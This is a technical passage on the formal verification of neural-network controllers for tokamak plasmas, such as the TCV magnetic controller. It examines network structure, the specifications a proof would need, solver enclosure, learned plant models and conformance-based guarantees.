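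The number of steps exaggerates the difference in one respect. The DIII-D run lasted three seconds, less than the five seconds of the quadrotor proof, and each step should add less error because a plant moves much less in a quarter-millisecond step than in a tenth-of-a-second one. The error per step would still have to be very small. To keep the computed set within twice its correct width, a tool can overestimate the width by at most 1.4 per cent per step over 50 steps, but by only 0.006 per cent per step over 12,000.

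Computing time is a smaller problem. At the speed CORA reached on the quadrotor, analysing 12,000 steps would take a little over two hours, although a plasma model would certainly be slower.

The smaller EXL-50U controller is probably the easiest of these to verify. Guo and colleagues trained it on a linear model of the plasma and coils, and verification tools handle linear plants much better than nonlinear ones. Its network is tiny, and its 650 steps are not many more than the 500 in the cart-and-pole benchmark. A proof would also have to include the PID loop for the vertical position and the voltage limits. It would hold only for the linear model, which predicted the vertical position poorly when Guo and colleagues compared it with a real discharge.

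### Does speed keep these networks small?

Controllers are often said to be small because they have only microseconds to compute, and this is partly true. A network with $P$ parameters needs roughly $P$ multiplications per step, or about $P \times r$ per second at $r$ steps per second. That is about 155 million multiplications per second for the DIII-D network, and it would be 70 trillion for a model with 7 billion parameters running at 10,000 steps per second. The processor would also have to read every parameter 10,000 times a second, which is more than any single graphics processor can manage. Large models therefore have to run slowly or plan several movements at once, with a smaller, faster controller beneath them.

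But most engineers have chosen networks much smaller than the limit. The vertical-position network on EXL-50U would need about 2 billion multiplications per second at its simulated rate, which one ordinary processor core can do. The balance network in *Helix 02* needs about 10 billion, which a graphics processor can easily do.

For very small networks, the surrounding software can affect run time more than the arithmetic does. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 56 microseconds per run for their 1,382-parameter network, with a worst case of 413. The drone policy in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues, 2017) has about four times as many parameters but took only 7 microseconds. Most of the 56 microseconds was presumably spent on starting the calculation and moving data. At 10,000 steps per second, each step would last 100 microseconds, which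 is long enough for the average run of Guo and colleagues' network but not for the slowest.

The form of the input probably explains a controller's size better than its speed does. The small policies do one narrow task and receive a few dozen numbers that other software has already extracted, or at most about a hundred raw sensor readings. The policies that take images must locate objects and interpret the instruction themselves. An engineer who wants a fast, verifiable controller therefore has some freedom to keep it small, but only by leaving perception to another system that the proof does not cover.

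## What would it take to verify the TCV plasma controller?

A team at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center built the first learned controller to hold a tokamak plasma by setting the coil voltages directly. They trained it in simulation and ran it on the TCV tokamak without adjusting its weights. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller's network, sensors and accuracy targets in enough detail to state what a proof would have to show.

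### The network

The network receives 92 measurements from TCV ten thousand times a second. They are the magnetic flux through 34 wire loops, the magnetic field at 38 probes, the currents in 19 control coils, and the difference in current between the coils that drive the plasma current. It also receives targets, such as the desired plasma current and 32 points on the desired plasma boundary. It returns a voltage for each of the 19 control coils.

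A control step lasts 100 microseconds, but signal processing and logging take up half of it, leaving 50 microseconds for the network. To meet this limit, Degrave and colleagues chose a network small enough to stay in the processor's cache and used a larger, recurrent network only in training.

The first layer has 256 neurons. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales their values to a common mean and spread, and each value then passes through a tanh function. The next three layers have 256 neurons each and use exponential linear units (ELU). For each coil, the last layer outputs a voltage and the amount of random variation to try around it during training. The version that runs on TCV outputs only the voltage.

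The full network has 266,280 parameters. Degrave and colleagues do not state the number of inputs, but the count allows an estimate. With $n$ inputs and $k$ outputs, the parameters add up to

$$\underbrace{256n + 256}_{\text{first layer}} + \underbrace{512}_{\text{LayerNorm}} + \underbrace{3 \times 65{,}792}_{\text{ELU layers}} + \underbrace{257k}_{\text{outputs}}.$$

With 38 outputs, two for each coil, 228 inputs give 266,278 parameters, two short of the 266,280 total. With 40 outputs, 226 inputs give exactly 266,280, but it isn't clear what the two extra outputs would be. Either way, the network has roughly 228 inputs, of which about 136 are targets.

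Verification is slightly easier because the targets for an experiment are fixed in advance. At any given step they are constants, and only the 92 measurements can vary.

### Results on the machine

A conventional controller forms the plasma and hands over to the network. In the basic test, the network took over after 87 milliseconds, raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kA, stretched the plasma vertically, moved it by 10 cm, changed the shape of its boundary and then returned the plasma to its initial condition. Degrave and colleagues thought it reasonable to aim for a current within 5 kA of the target and a boundary within 2 cm. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for this test and four harder plasmas.

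| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Height 1.9 times the width | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| "Negative triangularity" (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" (two magnetic crossing points close together) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In another experiment, the controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

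An average error of 1.6 cm over 32 boundary points does not bound the error at each point, and some points were probably more than 2 cm off at times. If so, the 2 cm specification is false for that plasma and no tool could prove it. The measured errors are also uncertain, because the program that reconstructs the boundary after each experiment is typically accurate to about 1 cm.

Degrave and colleagues did not mathematically analyze the controller's robustness, leaving that for future work. They warn that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions" (sudden losses of the plasma) and recommend a separate protection system for any machine that cannot tolerate disruptions.

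### The statement to prove

The plant's state consists mainly of electric currents. They flow in the coils, in the plasma and in the metal walls of the vessel, where changing magnetic fields induce currents that the network's sensors don't measure directly. In simplified form, the model is

$$M\dot I + R\,I + \dot\Psi_p = V, \qquad \psi = F(I, \theta).$$

The first equation is a circuit equation for the currents $I$ in the coils and walls. $M$ and $R$ are their inductances and resistances, $\Psi_p$ is the magnetic flux through them from the plasma, and $V$ is the applied voltage, which is zero for the walls. A similar equation governs the plasma current $I_p$. The second equation balances pressure against magnetic force to determine the magnetic flux $\psi$ throughout the vessel, and therefore the plasma's shape. The vector $\theta$ holds the uncertain plasma parameters. The simulator that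 *FGE* (2025) describes solves these equations together, but it computes $F$ numerically, and most verification tools need a formula.

At step $k$ the network issues the command

$$u_k = \pi(y_{k-1} + n_{k-1},\; r_{k-1}),$$

where $y$ is the vector of true sensor values, $n$ is the noise and $r$ is the vector of targets. The index $k-1$ is there because in training each command used the measurements from the step before. A proof would have to cover every starting state in an initial set, every $\theta$ in some range and every noise sequence within some limit. One candidate specification is that, for one second after the handover,

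$$|I_p - I_p^{\text{target}}| \le 5\text{ kA}, \qquad d_i \le 2\text{ cm}, \qquad |I_j| \le I_j^{\max},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of boundary point $i$ from its target, for all 32 points, and $I_j$ is the current in coil $j$, for all 19 coils.

The first difficulty is defining the initial set. Degrave and colleagues started each training run from a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier experiment, but on the machine the plasma differs somewhat at every handover. If the reconstruction is only accurate to 1 cm, the initial set has to allow for an error of about that size, which uses up half of the permitted 2 cm before the controller acts.

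The plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure, and how strongly its current concentrates at the centre also varied in training. The simulator drew new values for each run and then held them constant. A proof that also held them constant wouldn't cover a plasma whose pressure rises during the run, as it did when TCV's operators switched on the extra heating. Letting the parameters change at every step would cover this case, but it would also include fluctuations that no real plasma undergoes, so the tool would need limits on how fast the parameters can change.

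Noise causes a similar problem. The simulator used Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so an engineer would have to choose a cut-off. With 92 measurements at 10,000 steps per second, a one-second run contains 920,000 noise values. If the cut-off were six standard deviations, about one run in 550 would include a value beyond it, and the proof wouldn't apply to that run. Reachability analysis also allows all 92 errors to take their worst possible values at every step, whereas much of the real noise averages out. The computed set of states could therefore be much larger than the set the machine would actually reach.

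The delays are easier to handle. The tool can represent a one-step delay by adding up to 92 state variables to hold the previous measurements. The simulator also included fixed delays for the sensors and power supplies, identified from data, and each adds more state variables.

When a coil current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time. Degrave and colleagues trained the policy to request higher voltages when a current crosses zero. Modelling the fault would add abrupt switching in up to 19 coils. It would be easier to prove the extra condition that the network never requests a low voltage near zero current. If that holds, the plant model can leave the fault out.

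A proof would also apply to only one experiment, since Degrave and colleagues trained a separate policy for each one, usually in one to three days. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tested a policy on targets it wasn't trained for. In simulation, raising the target current by 10 kA increased the average error from 0.5 to 2.8 kA. Raising it by 20 kA increased the error to 5.7 kA, which exceeds the 5 kA specification.

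### ELU and LayerNorm

Verification tools need a way to bound every operation in a network. Sasaki and colleagues give ReLU, sigmoid and tanh as examples of functions that CORA and CROWN-Reach support. They don't mention ELU or LayerNorm, although CROWN-Reach also accepts custom operators. Most closed-loop tools would probably need added support for both, but neither looks like a fundamental obstacle.

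The ELU function is

$$\text{ELU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & z > 0 \\ e^z - 1 & z \le 0. \end{cases}$$

ELU's slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its graph is convex and a verification tool can bound it between two parallel lines, as it does for ReLU. For inputs between −1 and 1, the lines are 0.20 apart vertically, compared with 0.50 for ReLU.

ELU also benefits more from narrow input ranges. Halving a small range cuts the height of ELU's band to about a quarter, while it only halves the height for a ReLU neuron whose corner is in the middle of the range. But ELU is curved everywhere below zero, so an ELU neuron with a negative input always adds some error, whereas a ReLU neuron that stays off adds none.

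LayerNorm is harder because it links all the neurons in a layer. It turns each value $z_i$ into

$$\gamma_i\,\frac{z_i - m}{s} + \beta_i,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and (apart from a tiny constant) the standard deviation of all 256 values, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are trained parameters. Subtracting the mean is linear, so a zonotope can represent it exactly. The division isn't linear, and $s$ depends on every measurement.

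However, $s$ is a single number. If a tool can show that $s$ varies by at most one per cent over the current set, dividing by it changes each normalised value by at most about one per cent. The error is also the same factor for all 256 neurons, so a tool that stores it once adds much less padding than one that treats it as 256 separate errors. The bounds become useless only if the set is so wide that $s$ might be close to zero.

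OvertPoly and similar mixed-integer tools would have more trouble, because they can't encode curved functions such as tanh and ELU exactly.

### An instability faster than the benchmarks'

A tall plasma is unstable because, if it drifts up or down, the magnetic forces push it further in the same direction. Degrave and colleagues give a growth rate of more than 1.4 kHz for the tallest plasma in the table. At 1.4 kHz, a small uncorrected error grows in proportion to $e^{1400t}$, with $t$ in seconds, or by 15 per cent per control step. An error of one micrometre would reach a centimetre in 66 steps, or 6.6 milliseconds.

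The cart-and-pole benchmark is about as unstable per step. Its equations imply that an uncorrected tilt of the pole grows by a factor of $e$ in about nine steps, which is one growth time. So the plasma's instability per step is not far beyond what CORA has handled, at least for a reduced initial set. But the benchmark lasts for only about 54 growth times, whereas one second of the tallest plasma would last for 1,400. The basic sequence is less unstable, with a growth rate that rose to 150 Hz, or 1.5 per cent per step, when the network stretched the plasma.

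As a simplified example, suppose the vertical error grows by a factor of 1.15 per step without control, and the network's command subtracts 0.20 times the error. The true factor is then 0.95, so the error shrinks. As in the two-neuron example, a tool that doesn't track how the command depends on the state adds the two numbers and gets 1.35. A tool that does track it also needs a tight bound on how strongly the command responds to the error. If its lower bound on the 0.20 is below 0.15, the computed factor exceeds 1 and the computed range of errors grows without limit.

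Once the computed factor is safely below 1, though, each step shrinks the old padding before adding new padding, and the total levels off. If the targets are constant and the computed set eventually fits inside an earlier one, the tool can stop, because the same argument covers every later step. Whether the proof can cover all 10,000 steps therefore depends mostly on how tight the bounds are. With tight enough bounds it could run for a long time, but if they are too loose it will probably fail within the first hundred steps.

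For a real plasma, the tool has to achieve this in every direction of the state at once, including the currents in the vessel walls. In most of the experiments, the targets also changed over time, so the computed set would have to follow a moving plasma.

### The gap, measure by measure

For each measure, the table compares the TCV controller's value with the largest value in any ARCH-COMP proof that covers the full initial set. These largest values come from different benchmarks.

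| Measure | Largest in a full proof | TCV controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one network | 500 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Parameters | 20,801 | 266,280 | 13 |
| Inputs that can vary | 12 | 92 | 8 |
| Commands | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| State variables | 12 | at least 20, probably hundreds | 2 to more than 30 |
| Control steps | 50 | 10,000 per second | 200 |
| Neurons in the unrolled loop | 25,000 | 10.2 million | 410 |

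Network size accounts for little of the gap. FABRIC has verified a unicycle controller with 1,000 neurons, almost as many as the TCV controller has. The number of parameters mainly affects how much computation the matrix multiplications take, and open-loop tools already perform these on far larger networks.

The number of steps has the largest ratio of the basic measures, and it is the main reason the unrolled loop would have 40,000 hidden layers. This number is a serious problem for any method that puts the whole run into one calculation. For a tool that works one step at a time, it matters less than the ratio suggests, for the reason given above.

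The plant is probably the biggest obstacle. The 19 coil currents and the plasma current make 20 state variables, and the currents in the walls add more. Degrave and colleagues do not give a total, but the circuit model for the EXL-50U tokamak has 386. Splitting the initial set made several of the competition's proofs succeed, but it becomes infeasible if every dimension has to be split. Halving the range of each of 20 currents gives about a million pieces, and doing the same for 386 state variables gives about $10^{116}$. A linear plant of this size would be manageable, but the plasma's shape depends nonlinearly on the currents.

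Tracey and colleagues report that a typical step of the plasma simulation took about two seconds on one processor core during training, so a run of 10,000 steps took about five hours. Propagating a set of states would take longer than simulating one trajectory, perhaps much longer. But Degrave and colleagues typically ran 5,000 simulators in parallel for one to three days, or 120,000 to 360,000 simulator-hours per policy. With that much computing, a verification run could analyse a few hundred pieces even if each took a hundred times as long as a simulation. Computing power is therefore not the main constraint if a few hundred pieces are enough and a tool can bound the plasma equations at all.

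A reasonable first target would be much narrower than the specification above. A tool could take one plasma with constant targets and a low growth rate, replace the plasma equations with a linear model around that state, bound the noise, and try to prove that the current and vertical position stay within limits for a few hundred steps. The tool would still need new support for ELU and LayerNorm. The result would not cover the difficult shapes, but the attempt would test whether current tools can keep the computed factor below 1 with the real network in the loop.

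### Later controllers on TCV

Tracey and colleagues kept the general design and improved the training. They compared three controllers on a simple plasma with constant targets, both in simulation and on TCV. The shape error is again an average.

| Controller | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated training with a stricter reward for shape | 0.18 | 0.86 |

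The third controller was the most accurate in simulation but not on the machine, where its error was nearly five times larger. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was close to the edge of the training range, and that the third controller was less robust to this. Ranking these controllers by bounds proved for the simulator's model might have led to the same wrong choice, unless the proofs covered the full range of resistances, in which case they could have exposed the weakness before the experiment.

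The snowflake experiment shows why short proofs aren't enough. The new controller placed the magnetic crossing points with an average error of 1.7 cm, compared with 3.7 cm for the earlier one. But 0.58 seconds after the handover, or nearly 5,800 steps, vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted. A proof for 50 steps would have covered only the first 5 milliseconds. Before the loss of control, the plasma's boundary had been switching between the two crossing points. A verifier would have to treat each switch as an abrupt change in how the boundary is defined. Because the points were so close together, it would also have to allow for either one defining the boundary during much of the run.

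Another change by Tracey and colleagues makes verification slightly harder. To remove a persistent error in the plasma current, they gave the network the average of all past values of that error as an extra input. This reduced the error considerably in simulation, but it also gives the controller a simple form of memory, which the verification tool must include in the state.

Their method for faster training could be more useful to a verifier. They divided a long experiment into two or three parts and trained on the parts in parallel, as well as on the full run. A proof could be divided in the same way. The tool would choose a set of states for each boundary between parts, then check in parallel that every state in one set leads into the next. The padding from one part wouldn't carry over to the next. Each set would have to contain every state in which the previous part could end, whereas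 in training the starting state of a part didn't have to match the end of the previous one exactly.

The inverse Grad-Shafranov network of Wang and colleagues, named after the equation for the plasma's force balance, changes the problem more fundamentally. It only sets target currents for the coils, while conventional controllers handle the voltages and the plasma's vertical stability. In the main test, the shape error averaged about 7 mm once the plasma had reached its intended shape. It averaged about 2.5 cm during the preceding transition, partly because the error was measured against the next target shape. A single network can handle many shapes, and training one took about six hours on one graphics processor.

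The main advantage for verification is that control of the fast instability no longer depends directly on the network. Engineers can analyse the conventional controllers with established methods, provided that the network's current targets stay within limits and don't change too quickly. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how quickly the targets change, because the network's requests could otherwise conflict with the position control. Checking that the targets stay within the coil limits for every allowed input is an open-loop problem involving a fairly small network. The attention block that encodes the shape would be the hardest part to bound.

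Such a check could cover the rare cases that testing leaves uncertain. For the network used in one of the experiments, the median error was about 18 amperes per coil, which is acceptable on TCV, but one per cent of the test cases had errors above 105 amperes. An open-loop proof could bound the targets over the whole input range. It wouldn't prove that the plasma stays within 2 cm of the desired shape, because the system doesn't correct measured shape errors, so its accuracy depends on how well the physics model matches the plasma.

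## What can be proved when the plant has no simple equations?

Closed-loop tools bound the sums, products and sines in the plant's formula, $x' = f(x, u)$, one at a time. FGE, the simulator used to train the TCV policy, has no such formula because it solves a set of equations at every time step.

### What FGE computes and leaves out

A plasma's shape depends on the magnetic field, and part of that field comes from the current in the plasma itself, so FGE has to find a current distribution and a field that are consistent with each other. For TCV, it lays a grid of 28 by 65 points over a cross-section of the vessel and treats the plasma as thin current filaments, one at each grid point inside the plasma. The result must satisfy both the force balance (the Grad-Shafranov equation) and the circuit equations.

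The program starts from a guess, measures how far the equations are from balancing, and corrects the guess by Newton's method until the mismatch is tiny. According to *FGE*, this takes about two corrections per step and less than 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Each correction includes a search for the plasma's edge. The edge either touches the wall (a "limited" plasma) or passes through a magnetic crossing point called an X-point (a "diverted" plasma).

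FGE, the simulator that Degrave and colleagues used, left out the transport of heat and current. In a real plasma, heating raises the pressure at some depth and the heat then spreads, while the current slowly redistributes itself. The simulator instead used polynomial profiles fixed by the total plasma current and two other numbers. The latest version can compute how the current spreads, but the user still has to supply the temperature and density.

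FGE reproduced 1.7 seconds of a real TCV discharge very closely, but its developers had set the pressure and one measure of the current distribution to values reconstructed from that same discharge. A proof about a future discharge can't use such values, so it would have to cover a range of possible ones. Degrave and colleagues also trained the policy to avoid conditions that they knew the simulator represents poorly. A proof would have to show that the plasma never enters those conditions.

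### Why an iterative solver is hard to enclose

A tool could try to push a whole set of states through Newton's method, but the set tends to grow. Consider a much simpler problem, solving $x^2 = p$ for every $p$ between 1 and 1.2. The positive answers lie between 1 and 1.096. Newton's method replaces a guess $x$ with

$$x - \frac{x^2 - p}{2x}.$$

If the tool starts with all guesses in $[0.99, 1.11]$ and bounds each $x$ in the formula separately, one correction gives about $[0.87, 1.23]$. This interval is about three times as wide as the first, even though the method works well for single numbers.

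The interval Newton method corrects only the midpoint $m$ and uses the whole interval $X$ just for the slope:

$$N(X) = m - \frac{m^2 - p}{2X}.$$

This gives $[0.998, 1.100]$. Because the result lies inside the starting interval, a theorem guarantees that $X$ contains exactly one answer for each $p$. For FGE, the slope becomes a matrix of derivatives with a row for each unknown, and TCV's grid has 1,820 points. The tool would have to bound this matrix over the whole set and show that it stays invertible. That might work for a very small set, but a larger one is harder because the derivatives jump when a different point starts to define the plasma's edge.

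The equation can also have several solutions. For simplified versions, mathematicians have proved that the solution is unique below certain thresholds, and *Qualitative bifurcation diagram for Grad-Shafranov type equations* (2026) extends such results to more general equations. *Multiple solutions to the static forward free-boundary Grad-Shafranov problem on MAST-U* (2025) cites earlier work by Ham and Farrell that found several solutions numerically for plasmas with a fixed boundary. A proof that covers only the solution FGE finds might not apply to a plasma that settles into another one.

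The initial set also needs care, because FGE combines differential equations for the circuits with an algebraic condition, the force balance. Users can't freely choose the starting states of such systems, because those states must satisfy the algebraic conditions (Johnson, 2018, *Simulation-Based Reachability Analysis for High-Index Large Linear Differential Algebraic Equations*). Most combinations in a box of coil currents and plasma currents would violate force balance.

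### From the state to the measurements

A tool also has to bound the sensor readings for each set of states. This is fairly easy for TCV's magnetic sensors, because the flux through a wire loop is a sum of currents, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the geometry. Once a tool has a zonotope for the currents in the plasma, coils and walls, it can bound the ideal readings without further over-approximation, then account for noise and delays.

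Cameras are much harder. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid modelling the image. They assume that the software behind the camera estimates the state with an error $e$ of limited size, so the closed loop becomes

$$x' = f(x,\ \pi(x + e),\ d),$$

where $d$ is a disturbance. They then compute a function $V(x,t)$, the smallest safety margin that the system will have between time $t$ and the horizon if $e$ and $d$ always take their worst values. The system is safe from every state where $V$ is positive. A solver computes $V$ backwards in time on a grid of states.

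In one test, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turned these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues set limits on the network's estimation errors based on its errors on a set of simulated images. They could verify that the starting state was safe when the limits covered 99.68 per cent of those errors. At 99.7 per cent, the original controller was no longer safe, though some controllers with different gains were.

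The remaining 0.32 per cent could still affect many runs. If the camera took ten images a second and their errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. The aircraft would probably survive one bad image, but the proof wouldn't cover that run. Real errors cluster, because one patch of glare spoils many images in a row, so fewer runs would be affected, but more severely.

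Another test involved a rover whose position error grows by 10 centimetres for each second it drives with its headlights off. Here the controller was a neural network, and α,β-CROWN bounded its commands over all possible errors, which led to a rule for how long the rover can safely drive in the dark. On a similar rover problem, the set of states that could lead to a collision was 1.9 to 3.2 times larger by volume when the researchers used NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets. They had NNV enclose its set in a box after each step, which discards the relationships between variables.

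The grid limits this method to small systems. With 101 points per dimension, the aircraft's three state variables need about a million grid points, and a system with 12 would need about $10^{24}$. The solver's values of $V$ are also approximate, so a strictly sound proof would need a bound on the grid error.

### A linear model with an error term

If a plant has no usable formula, engineers can substitute a model that does. The oldest choice is a linear model around a reference trajectory $(\bar x_k, \bar u_k)$:

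$$x_{k+1} = \bar x_{k+1} + A_k(x_k - \bar x_k) + B_k(u_k - \bar u_k) + \ell_k.$$

The term $\ell_k$ stands for everything the linear part does not capture, and the proof is sound if the tool has a guaranteed bound on $\ell_k$.

FGE can produce such a model. It eliminates the plasma's current distribution and keeps mainly the currents in the coils and walls, so the number of variables doesn't depend on the size of the grid. With TCV's 19 coils and the 80 patterns of wall current that FGE's developers used in the simulated discharge, the state would have about 100 variables, which is manageable for a linear plant.

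The developers compared the linear and full versions on a fictitious tokamak by giving the plasma vertical kicks. The two agreed almost exactly until a kick pushed a diverted plasma against the wall, making it limited. The linear model was then clearly wrong, and became accurate again only as the plasma returned to its starting position. TCV's basic test sequence included a planned change from limited to diverted, so analyzing it would require at least two linear models and a way to bound the transition.

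Agreement in a few simulations also doesn't bound $\ell_k$. If a plant has one state variable and its second derivative never exceeds $M$, the error is at most $Mr^2/2$ for states within $r$ of the reference. If the linear part shrinks deviations by a factor $a$ per step, the computed half-width obeys

$$r_{k+1} = a\,r_k + \tfrac{1}{2}M r_k^2.$$

It shrinks only if $r_k$ is below $2(1-a)/M$. Above this threshold it grows, and the growth accelerates.

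This can happen with ordinary machinery. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) modelled an industrial robot whose joint friction includes the term $\tanh(20v)$, where $v$ is the joint's speed. This term is always between −1 and 1, but its second derivative reaches about 308, so the formula allows an error of up to 154 for speeds within 1 of zero. For some of their models, the computed error diverged over several steps. Tighter bounds would help with friction, since its formula is known. For FGE, a guaranteed bound on the second derivatives would again require enclosing the solver.

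### A learned model of the plant

Another option is to train a neural network $\hat f$ to imitate the plant and verify the controller against it. Tools can bound a network, so the plant becomes as tractable as the controller. To transfer the proof to the original plant, one needs a number $\varepsilon$ such that

$$|f(x,u) - \hat f(x,u)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every state and command in the region, and the tool must widen the set by $\varepsilon$ at each step. Tests can measure the error only at the points tested. To cover the space between them, an engineer needs a limit on how quickly the error can vary and a dense enough grid of tests, which is hopeless in 100 dimensions. In practice $\varepsilon$ is usually an estimate.

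*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that can verify learned models together with learned controllers. DiffReach describes every set by a linear function plus a box, sometimes with a small correction for time. CROWN's linear bounds on a network take the same form if the upper and lower bounds share a slope, so DiffReach can pass a set between network and plant without losing the linear relationships. All the arrays have a fixed size, so a graphics processor can analyse many sets at once. The tool can also calculate how the size of a set depends on the network's weights, so training can penalise weights that lead to wide sets.

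The largest example, a simulated swarm of six quadrotors, had 72 state variables, six times as many as the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. The quadrotors act on one another as if springs joined them to the swarm's centre. DiffReach computed reachable sets for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds in about 0.2 seconds. In the position dimensions, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 random simulations. The true reachable set is at least as wide as that spread, so the computed sets were at most 37% too wide on average.

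The swarm was probably easier to analyse than its 72 dimensions suggest, because each quadrotor interacts with the others only through the springs. The bounds were looser for a simulated robot arm with 40 state variables. The computed range for the position of its tip was 1.8 times the simulated spread in one direction and 2.0 times in the other, and splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4. Longer horizons were also a problem in tests of a quadrotor with a neural controller, where the computed sets became infinitely large in 42 per cent of cases without splitting and in 24 per cent with it.

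The hardware test used a different system, a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block around a forbidden area. The planner computed reachable sets for many candidate plans about ten times a second and chose a plan with a low combined cost. Shen and Chou did not measure a success rate on the robot. The planner penalised plans whose sets touched the forbidden area but didn't rule them out, and the guarantees apply to the learned model of the block. Shen and Chou suggest adding a measured error bound to the sets, which would make the guarantee statistical.

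### Sets built from recorded runs

Some methods estimate the reachable set directly from runs, without a model of the plant. The simplest version needs only one number per run, such as the largest distance between the plasma's boundary and its target. However complicated the plant is, the chance that the next run's value exceeds the worst from the first $n$ runs is at most $1/(n+1)$, provided that all $n+1$ runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

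This would work with FGE today. The simulated 1.7-second discharge took 226 seconds to compute, so at that rate 999 one-second runs would take a desktop computer about 37 hours. The result would be a limit that the next simulated run has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding.

The drawback is that "the next run" has a random start and random noise, whereas a proof covers the worst start and the worst noise. Lin and colleagues tested the difference on their rover by simulating 10,000 runs from each grid state with random errors. The estimate had settled after a tenth of the runs, but it missed many states from which a collision was possible. Random errors rarely all push the rover in the same direction, so more runs would hardly have helped.

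### Enlarging a model until it covers the data

Conformance checking, the remedy that Althoff and colleagues describe for gaps in a model, also applies here. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) calls a model reachset conformant if, in every test case, the measured output stays inside the model's reachable set at all times. To achieve this, engineers add uncertain terms to the model's equations, such as a disturbance on each state and an error on each sensor. One method in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) gradually enlarges these terms until all the measurements fit.

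Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff's method, ConfID, finds suitable sizes for the uncertainty sets in one calculation. It fixes the sets' shapes and solves a linear program for the scaling factors that make the reachable sets small while still covering the data. It also widens the model to compensate for its linearisation error. Models fitted to 200 runs of an industrial robot covered about 98 per cent of new runs.

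Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried the approach on a car brake, whose friction depends on temperature, water and rust. They fitted one model to six braking tests under different conditions, and the model's reachable sets also enclosed the measurements from two further tests. They treated the hydraulic unit's inner workings as unknown, trained a neural network on the pressure data and added uncertainty around the network's predictions.

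If $d$ is the number of fitted sizes and $n$ the number of test runs, the expected chance that a new run stays inside the sets is at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

The brake model has six uncertain terms. With a separate size for each and six tests, the formula guarantees only 14 per cent, and Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests. A 99 per cent guarantee would take 599 tests. A TCV model with a separate size for each of 100 state variables and 92 measurements would need 19,199 tests for the same guarantee, so engineers would have to let many of the uncertain terms share a size.

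A reachset-conformant model can also give wrong results in a control loop. Suppose a machine's first output is $w$, which is either $-1$ or $1$, and its second is $-w + u$. A model with outputs $w$ and $w + u$ is reachset conformant because it has the same reachable set at each step for every fixed $u$. But if a controller sets $u$ to minus the first output, the machine's second output is $-2w$, which is either $-2$ or $2$, while the model's is always $0$. A verification tool that tracks how the command depends on the measurement could therefore "prove" that the machine's second output is always $0$, which is false.

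Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that reachset conformance still holds under feedback. In this example, that result applies only if the tool treats the first output and the command as independent. The same loss of information made the box grow by a factor of 1.9 per step in the two-neuron system. ConfID can avoid this because it can also fit trace-conformant models, which must reproduce each measured run as a whole. In its experiments, these models' sets were almost the same size as those of the reachset-conformant models. The trace-conformant models reproduced 98 per cent of the new pendulum runs as a whole, compared with none for the reachset-conformant models.

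### Two treatments of plasma heat

Experiments on DIII-D give some idea of how much an incomplete plant model can matter. Subbotin and colleagues trained two generations of controllers, RL24 and RL25, on a simulator that includes plasma temperature and density, but handled heat differently in each generation.

| | RL24 | RL25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma heat in training | temperature starts at a random value and then falls | measured temperature and density profiles, scaled by a random factor of up to 4 and held constant |
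| Plasma states for training | 119 or 1,898 | 2,230 |
| Magnetic sensors | 94 | 78 or 69 |
| Errors on DIII-D | below 2 cm at low pressure, larger at high pressure | about 1.5 cm in shape and 1 cm in position, with no visible effect of pressure |

RL24's simulation contained more physics, because a transport model determined how the plasma cooled. But it had no heating beams, so the controllers trained mostly on low-pressure plasmas that were cooling. On the machine, one of them kept control of a plasma with 7.5 megawatts of beam heating, but with larger errors that disappeared when the beams switched off. RL25's frozen profiles were less realistic but covered high pressures throughout each run.

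The two generations also differed in their sensors, training data and reference discharges, and Subbotin and colleagues tested them in separate sessions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the heat model. Still, RL24's errors grew with pressure, as one would expect if the heat model caused them. If so, a crude model that covers the full range of pressures may be more useful for verification than a detailed one that covers too little of it.

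RL25 typically missed the target height of the X-point by about 4 cm, and this error hardly depended on pressure. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the error to the current near the plasma's edge, which training did not control. A proof that allowed for every possible pressure but assumed the wrong edge current could be wrong by a similar amount, twice the tolerance the TCV team set for the boundary.

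### From the model to the machine

A proof about the model applies to the machine only if the model's reachable sets contain everything the machine can do. The evidence for that is a finite number of runs, so even a rigorous proof establishes its conclusion about the machine only with some probability.

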